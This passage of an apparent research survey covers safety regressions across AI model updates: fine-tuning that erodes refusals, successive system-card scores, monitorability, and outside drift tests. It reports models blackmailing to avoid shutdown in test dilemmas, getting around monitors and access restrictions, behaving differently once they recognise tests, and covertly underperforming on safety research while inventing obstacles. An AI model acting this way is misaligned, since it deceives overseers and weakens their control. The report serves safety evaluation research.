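Negative flips can also build up while the average stays level. If every update turns 19 safe answers unsafe and 19 unsafe answers safe, then after three updates all 50 unsafe answers could be to prompts that the original version handled safely. Comparing each version with the previous one would show only 19 negative flips each time, so the developer needs the original version's answers to see all 50.

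### Training to avoid regressions

Machine-learning researchers have tried to both measure and prevent negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items, which is 1.9% for the chatbot above. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language classifiers after even the slightest change to training. It proposes training the new model under a limit on negative flips, in practice by having it imitate the old model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the old and new models' weights, which cut negative flips by up to a factor of three and kept the new model's gain in accuracy.

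These methods reduce the number of flips but don't eliminate them, and small updates are not necessarily safer. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when a new language model was only slightly better than the old one. On some tasks the rate exceeded 60%, partly because the scoring of summaries counted even small declines. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to predict which answers an update will make worse. It covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming and found no universal signal, so developers still have to rerun the old prompts.

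A limit on negative flips has the same weakness as a non-inferiority margin, because the permitted losses can add up over a series of updates. Imitating the reference version instead of the latest one would avoid this.

### Tests by customers

Companies that build products on someone else's model need regression tests too. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on spotting abusive comments. They used four prompts and two sets of comments, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases. Even when it rose, at least one previously correct answer almost always became wrong. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. Between two snapshots behind the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo", accuracy fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose by about 4 with a prompt that included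 examples.

Ma and colleagues also found that 63.8% of the lost answers had not been borderline, since the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeats. In one of the two sets, 90% of the lost answers concerned abusive discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Because 10.9% of all answers regressed, Ma and colleagues think a test that fails on any lost answer would be unworkable, and they recommend a threshold for each meaningful group of prompts, such as abuse about politics.

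A narrow test can reveal a change that broad scores miss. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) checked whether Anthropic's Claude Haiku models kept the small tests that programmers embed in Python code. Haiku 3 kept them all, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A single failure is harder to interpret because identical runs can differ. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper describes this as a possible sign of a silent update, but one repeat is not enough to rule out chance.

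### Fine-tuning on harmless data

All these tests measure change after it has happened, but controlled experiments can show what causes it. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on common, harmless data could weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 66.0% of hostile prompts after fine-tuning on school mathematics and to 46.4% after fine-tuning on code. Two methods that replay old safety examples during the new training kept the rate below 2%.

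*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether clumsy fine-tuning damages the whole model. Fine-tuning a small multilingual model to summarise news improved its summaries, but a safety classifier flagged 4.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers. Random weight changes as large as those from another fine-tuning run caused no detectable rise. Applying only a quarter of that run's change raised the Korean rate by 4.0 points, with no detectable loss on its task. A developer who tested only the skill each update was meant to improve would have approved both fine-tuning changes.

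How well a model's safety training survives later fine-tuning seems to depend on how the model was made safe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models that had recently learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations removed this behavior, and in one case the harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had its developer's full safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. An update may therefore undo a safety fix from the previous update before it undoes the developer's original safety training.

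Safety learned earlier in training seems to last longer. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), harmless fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of models with ordinary pre-training, but barely raised it for models pre-trained for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pre-trained on positive accounts of AI remained better aligned even after all the models received the same post-training.

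### Several rounds in a row

Testing whether safety losses accumulate requires more than one round of fine-tuning. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 examples per subject. Their safety score, out of 100, combines refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two other small models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. They measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests.

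| Model and order of training | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: medicine, law, code, finance, science | Safety score | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Same, with SafeAnchor's protections | Safety score | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3: code, summaries, questions | Attack success (%) | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 | – | – |
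| Llama 3: summaries, questions, code | Attack success (%) | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 | – | – |
| Mistral: questions, summaries, code | Attack success (%) | 52.1 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | – | – |

In the first row, the losses grew over the first three rounds and then shrank. Guo and colleagues attribute the later, smaller losses to the refusal rate nearing its floor, so the slowdown does not indicate recovery.

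The second row comes closest to the problem of cumulative drift. SafeAnchor is designed to keep new training away from the parts of the model that matter for safety, and no measured loss in a single round exceeded 2.7 points. Each round would therefore pass a test that allowed a loss of 3 points from the previous version, yet the total loss after five rounds was 9.8 points. Guo and colleagues also included a monitor that compares the refusal rate with the original model's and triggers extra safety training if it falls by more than 5%. It triggered in only a few of 15 checks, although the broader safety score had fallen by almost 7% after three rounds. The original model was the right baseline, but the monitor tracked only refusals while other safety behaviours were also declining.

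Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training on code last often lowered the attack success rate again, but none of their sequences returned to the starting level. The average rate over the six orders rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. The effect of a training round also depended on what came before it. Llama 3's attack success rate right after training on science questions was 10.4% when they came first, but 47.7% on average when they came last. Testing an update on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence of what the same training would do to a later version. In the third row of the table, the second round left the attack success rate unchanged, so a comparison with the previous version would have shown no increase even though attacks succeeded five times as often as at the start.

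They also tried two remedies. Mixing examples of refusals into the training cut Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0%, but the model then refused 66.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 13.0%. A regression test needs such harmless prompts too, or a model that refuses almost everything will get a high score. The other remedy trained the model to match the original's output on the safety examples. The attack success rate was then 46.7% and the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 18.1%, both close to where they started, which is good only if the original model was safe enough.

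Training a model on its own answers can cause drift even without new data from outside. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used 20 harmful requests that their models initially refused or answered safely. In one variant, each step works as follows:

1. The model answers a request with a harmless cue attached, such as the word "Excellent".
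2. Training teaches the model to give the same answer without the cue.
3. The updated model produces the answer for the next step.

Qwen3 14B went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to 97%, and Phi-4 14B from 26% to 94%, while their performance in mathematics and instruction-following held up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the change. The models did not become less safe with the cue "Do not help with my request" or when trained on randomly chosen harmless prompts, but they did when trained on specially selected harmless prompts. The reported figures come from the point in training when harmful compliance peaked, and each step was an adjustment within one training run, far smaller than a product update.

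Deliberate retraining can also reverse losses quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training on ten examples cut a model's safety score from 100% to 0%. Brief training on the same ten examples, with refusals as the answers, raised it back to about 99%, which suggests that the first round of training had not erased the safe behaviour.

On balance, the experiments support the pessimistic assumption in the theory section that losses tend to add up when each version is trained from the last. But most of them used small models and left out the safety training that commercial developers repeat. Results for released models are more mixed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was fairly stable within model families, with the rate of unsafe answers on one test staying below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. But *Alignment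 Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found far fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors. The repeated-training experiments show what happens if nobody repairs the losses, so they are better evidence of a hazard than of how far commercial models have drifted.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also change behaviour in areas that nobody thought to test. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in 2025, and the models became broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It also occurs in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without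 Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

A test of the trained area would miss most emergent misalignment, and a small general test might miss it too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies considerably from question to question. Using the original model's internal activity before any narrow training, they could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. This might eventually help developers choose which prompts to rerun. But emergent misalignment usually starts with bad training data, so it is weaker evidence about routine updates than the experiments with harmless data.

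Good behaviour can spread as well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

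Kutasov and colleagues also trained on a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate, broader audit, where training on the test-like scenarios had not reduced misalignment.

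Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, had a similar effect. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which suggests that cumulative drift is not inevitable. But that later training was aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment does not show that the benefit would survive several rounds of training for other skills.

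### What a fixed test misses

The work on Claude also shows that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on that test was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The danger grows over a series of updates if the developer responds to each failed test by training on similar cases. The score on the fixed test then rises every time, regardless of how the model behaves in other situations. A developer can guard against this by keeping a second set of tests that never influences training.

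A fixed test also cannot reveal a type of failure that its designers did not foresee. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents with tools. A regression test made up of old chat prompts could have shown a steady score throughout this change. New tests can detect such failures only in later versions, unless the developer also runs them on the old ones.

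Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this by using models whose pre-training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, so a fall in the blackmail rate from one generation to the next could partly reflect familiarity with the test. The next section covers developers' measurements of test recognition.

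A model that genuinely passes its safety tests may still fail them after one more update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a model deliberately built to score well on safety tests and then become unsafe after a single small training step on harmless data. It stayed unsafe after hundreds of further steps. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a model, but the example means that good test results for one version cannot guarantee good results for the next.

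## What developers' successive system cards show

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. For people outside the company, these cards are the main long-run record of how a line of models has changed. Each card compares the new model with at least one earlier model, so in principle a reader could follow a score from card to card and add up the changes. OpenAI's recent cards are a good place to try this. The company published seven cards or additions to cards for its main models between 9 July and 29 October 2026, and GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November.

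### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In the next generation, GPT-6, the more capable Astra became the top model. The table draws on these 2026 OpenAI documents: the *GPT-5.6 System Card*; *GPT-5.6*, which covers the August update; the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and its appendix; and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, which covers the October update.

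| Date | Release | Newly tested | Carried over | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Scores at several levels of reasoning effort | Hard conversations, image tests | GPT-5.5 and older models back to GPT-5.1 |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions for ChatGPT | Six tests for users under 18 | Safeguards from the July card | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update |
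| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Obeying restrictions, messages between agents, evading monitors | Hard conversations, under-18 and health tests | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Revised versions of five alignment tests | Safeguards from the July card | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, new versions for ChatGPT | MentalHealthBench, a further test of deception | Safeguards from the July card | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |

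OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October without its own system card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead repeats the under-18, jailbreak, health and alignment tests for the new model. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna again three days later, and its *Deployment safety* lists that update as an addendum to the Luna card. GPT-6 Luna had three documented versions in under six weeks.

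The "carried over" column shows which parts of a safety case rest on older work. To learn what safeguards protected the October models, a reader has to go back to the July card. OpenAI also did not run the biology tests for its highest risk level on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the next level down. This is a reasonable use of a reference version, since Sol had stayed below the threshold on the harder tests.

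A model's name does not always identify what OpenAI tested. After 6 August, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI labelled the two versions "July" and "August" in the card. The same thing happened in October, when OpenAI put the new GPT-6 models into ordinary chat but kept the existing ones in Codex.

### Losses since the best version

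The August card is rare in reporting scores for successive ChatGPT models that OpenAI put through the same tests at the same time. Each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. The conversations are deliberately hard, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday use. The last row covers long conversations between the model and a simulated user.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
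|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Other sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update, the model it was replacing. It reported statistically significant declines in gore, sexual content and long conversations about self-harm, and no significant difference in the other categories.

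The first row shows what this choice of baseline can miss. The score for sexual content involving minors fell by 5.2 points in June and another 1.7 in August. The August drop was too small to count as a regression, but the total loss since May was 6.9 points. A comparison with the original GPT-5.5 Instant would not have revealed this loss either, because the August model still scored 9.3 points higher. Only a comparison with the best version so far reveals it, which is the rule that the simulations of medical software suggested.

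The size of the true loss is uncertain, but it is probably less than 6.9 points because the highest of several scores is usually inflated a little by chance. The tests also seem to be short. Every extremism score in the July and August cards matches a whole number out of 53, which suggests about 53 conversations, so a single answer would move the score by almost 2 points. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these rows. The scores also exclude the effect of a separate filter that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT against graphic sexual content.

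The July card shows a longer decline on a less serious subject. The score for gore, which covers graphic imagery but not help with violence, was 0.877 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.831 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.800 for GPT-5.5 and 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI named gore as the one category in which the new models did not perform similarly to earlier ones. By then the score had fallen by 0.17 over three releases, and almost half of that drop came before the release OpenAI remarked on.

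The August model's self-harm results differed between the simulated test and live use. OpenAI tried the model on real users before release and saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Live traffic is more realistic than a simulated user, but it contains few conversations as difficult as the simulated ones, so a decline in the hardest cases could go unnoticed.

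### Tests for users under 18

OpenAI first published separate tests for teenagers in its August card. They cover sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance on the chatbot, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content and 0.927 on emotional reliance. Its lowest score was 0.810, on eating disorders, where GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.637.

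Scores rose for a few weeks. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had built the rules for teenagers into Astra's post-training. On 22 September GPT-6 Sol also beat its predecessor in all six categories, and GPT-6 Luna beat its own predecessor in five. Luna scored lower in the sixth, self-harm, but the decline was not statistically significant.

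The October version of Luna, which free users began to receive on 8 October, reversed part of this. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, highlights the October card's emotional reliance score, which fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna. The share of answers that fell short of the standard therefore rose from about 7% to 27%. The article also reports lower scores on the card's tests of self-harm, gore and sexual content.

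Fifteen days earlier, a model with the same name had done better than GPT-5.6 Luna on emotional reliance. The October version may really have become worse, since OpenAI had adapted it for chat and its answers were much longer. But the comparison may also have changed, because the 0.927 figure is for the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting, while the September appendix names its comparison model only as GPT-5.6 Luna. A reader with both documents cannot work out how much of the change came from the model.

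Tests of a model also leave out much of what protects a teenager in practice. OpenAI announced a new mode, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts tried before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. This does not contradict OpenAI's scores, because parental alerts are a feature of the product and tests of the model's answers would not cover them.

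### Why the scores do not chain together

In each card in the series, OpenAI warns, in slightly varying words, that results from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. Policies, graders and test conversations change over time. When OpenAI lists an older model for comparison, it retests the latest version of that model, and the result can differ from the one it published at launch.

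Scores under the same model name can differ widely from one card to the next. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.585 on gore in the July card and 0.865 in the August card. The August model was a new version, and OpenAI ran that month's safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so the 0.28 increase does not show that the model improved. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to doctors, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 in August and 60.5 in September's Astra card.

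A model's score can differ between system cards because the developer has changed the test. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model can block a risky command, and one alignment test measures whether the first model then tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs according to the Astra card of 3 September, and in 7.3% according to the appendix of 22 September, for which OpenAI had slightly revised the test. A reader comparing the two figures would see a rise of almost half, even though the model was the same. OpenAI avoided this problem by running Astra again on the revised tests and publishing the new scores next to those of GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

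Developers withdraw other tests. In August OpenAI reported how well its models resisted malicious instructions hidden in connected apps, and every model scored between 0.998 and 1.000. In September it withdrew this test and a related one because recent models had saturated them, with nearly all scores at the top of the scale. Such a test is still worth running privately on later versions, as are prompts that every version so far has handled safely.

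OpenAI also merged the categories "hate" and "harassment" in July and renamed "violence" to "gore". Another test in the July card checks whether a coding agent overwrites a user's work. OpenAI tested earlier models with extra cautionary instructions in the prompt, but dropped them for GPT-5.6 because it had trained that model to be careful without them. The score for avoiding damage fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

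A less obvious problem is that OpenAI builds its set of hard conversations around cases that existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 5% of conversations, but not the same ones. A test made from the old model's failures would make the new model look much safer, although the two are equally safe, and it would contain few of the conversations in which the new model fails. The tests of fixed jailbreak prompts are an extreme case. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted 11.5% of the attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to score low. Half the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. OpenAI also reran old jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards,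 and found no material regressions.

### Comparisons on ordinary traffic

OpenAI's deployment simulation method avoids this selection problem. The company takes a sample of past conversations, has the new model write the last turn again, and counts the violations. In July it predicted about the same overall rate of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad answers on mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI concluded that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. That is a fair judgement for a single release, but it covers only the change from the previous model. Five such rises in a row would bring the rate from 0.05% to about 0.27%.

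The choice of comparison model matters here too. According to the July card, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, for instance by taking actions nobody had asked for. In September OpenAI ran a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's answers as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra therefore improved on a model that had itself been a step back from GPT-5.5. The simulation did not include GPT-5.5, so the two cards do not show how Astra compares with it.

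Forecasts are most valuable when someone checks them later, but this has proved difficult. OpenAI published predictions for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the model's later behavior. It promised to make such checks possible in future cards.

### Corrections in the open

Nearly all these problems are visible only because OpenAI disclosed them. It published the declines in its gore, sexual content and self-harm results next to the improvements, and said which were statistically significant. In the 22 September appendix, OpenAI reported that HealthBench scores fell by 3.8 points for GPT-6 Sol and 1.3 points for GPT-6 Luna, and linked the falls to much shorter answers. The GPT-5.6 card replaced a June preview in which OpenAI had said an updated version would follow.

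The Astra card also has a change log, with six entries for September. One corrects Astra's health scores, which were wrong because of a faulty test configuration. Another, from 9 September, adds that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Comparing the card with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), posted on release day, shows the effect of that revision. The overview's paragraph on alignment ends with the finding that Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same paragraph in the current card then mentions how test recognition limits the results.

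Logs like this disclose more than the summaries of framework revisions that Zhu checked, but they do not preserve everything. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, saying it caused confusion. The log records the removal but not the figures, so a reader who wants a complete series has to save each version of each card.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

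Models such as Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitorability is how well an overseer, usually a second model, can tell from this reasoning what the first model is doing. To measure it, OpenAI gives the model a task, asks the overseer a question about what happened, and compares the overseer's answer with the known truth.

Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers did worse with Astra when they saw only the reasoning or the reasoning and actions together, but somewhat better when they saw only the actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out information overseers needed, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared passages of equal length. In tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, Astra was also more successful than its predecessor.

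Controllability, a related measure, rose over three models. It is the share of cases in which a model can follow an instruction about the form or content of its own reasoning. Low scores are better because a model that cannot steer its reasoning probably cannot disguise it. For passages of about 1,000 tokens, the score was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The smaller GPT-6 Sol scored 23.2%. All the scores come from the same test, so this is one of the few changes in the series that a reader can follow over more than one step. OpenAI has not found the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the reasoning in training.

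OpenAI writes that if later generations decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It says it will give more details in the coming months.

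Committing to a fixed limit suits a problem that builds up, but the card does not state the limit, the measure it applies to, or the model OpenAI would use as the baseline. Like the margin in a drug trial, the limit would constrain very little if OpenAI chose it after seeing the next model's results.

### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI justified releasing Astra despite the decline by citing its alignment tests, in which Astra complied with restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. On one difficult security exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Such results are strong evidence only if the model would behave the same way outside a test, and Astra mentions that it might be in a test more often than its predecessors did.

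In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In a slightly smaller simulation later in September, the rate for GPT-6 Sol was 4.76%. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, with 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days for its work.

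OpenAI checked whether test recognition explained the improvement by excluding every coding task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is useful, but a model that puts less of its thinking into words could recognise a test without mentioning it, so the decline in monitorability also weakens this check.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the October card, GPT-6 Sol got around an access restriction in 28% of test runs and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%, both less often than the GPT-5.6 models. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI noted that the models often excused forbidden actions on the grounds that the environment was artificial. Most commonly, they mistook an ordinary restriction for a planted attack and ignored it. A score can therefore rise or fall between versions because the model interprets its situation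 differently.

### Quietly doing worse work

Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI found a fault that the card had not revealed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when the stated purpose was to make models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

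The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap was associated with Astra's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks might make a person hesitate, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But Astra hid its reluctance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

The September card included a reassuring result on a closely related question. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra as an assistant in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals to help. This can be true alongside the other finding, since poor work may not look like sabotage in any single run. The difference appeared only in a comparison between two framings of the same task, and showing that the behaviour was new required running the same comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol.

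The finding matters especially for safety cases because developers increasingly use models to write and run their safety tests. If a new version puts less effort into that work, the evidence for the next version gets weaker, and the next version's scores may not show it.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's cards show a different difficulty, as models become too capable for the tests to measure. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its thresholds. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic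 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher within three months.

The judgement of people who use the model every day may well be better evidence about a single release than a saturated test, but it is poorly suited to tracking change over many releases. Sixteen people cannot detect a small change between two versions, and their idea of what a junior researcher does may shift as the models take over more of the work.

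Google's cards for its Gemini models have often given the change in a safety score from an earlier model instead of the score itself. In its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google reported that the model broke its safety guidelines more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts with images. Google deserves credit for publishing a regression, but without the actual rates a reader cannot tell how safe either model was. To find the total change over several generations, the reader would have to add up the published differences and trust that Google had kept the test the same.

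## Outside measurement of unannounced model changes

System cards cover only the versions and tests that a developer chooses to report. Anyone who pays for access to a model can check it for changes by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. But answers vary from one request to the next even when the model has not changed, so a different answer is not enough to show a change.

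### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) made this kind of test widely known. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The eight tasks were two kinds of mathematics problem, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require combining several facts, programming, a US medical exam and visual puzzles.

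In the best-known task, Chen and colleagues asked the models to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers left out the instruction to reason, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March.

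The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a blog post, replied that the drop reflected a change in how the model answered, not a loss of ability. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite". Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it did not check them. The programming test had a similar weakness. The June model added explanatory text around its code, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

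The fall from 84% to 51% comes from the revised paper, which added composite numbers, so the original objection does not apply directly to this result. But habit could explain these figures too. The June model called almost 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half of them are composite. Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The critics had removed such easy cases from their own test. The match does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but it shows that a model could get the same score with little mathematical ability.

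Zou told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that drift happens and needs continuous monitoring. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI had openly released under different dates, whereas a tester trying to catch a silent update has to query the same model name repeatedly.

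### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The reference set can come from the same service at an earlier date or, for a model with public weights, from the tester's own copy. The test works as follows:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the reference and from the service, or 250 answers from each.
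2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).
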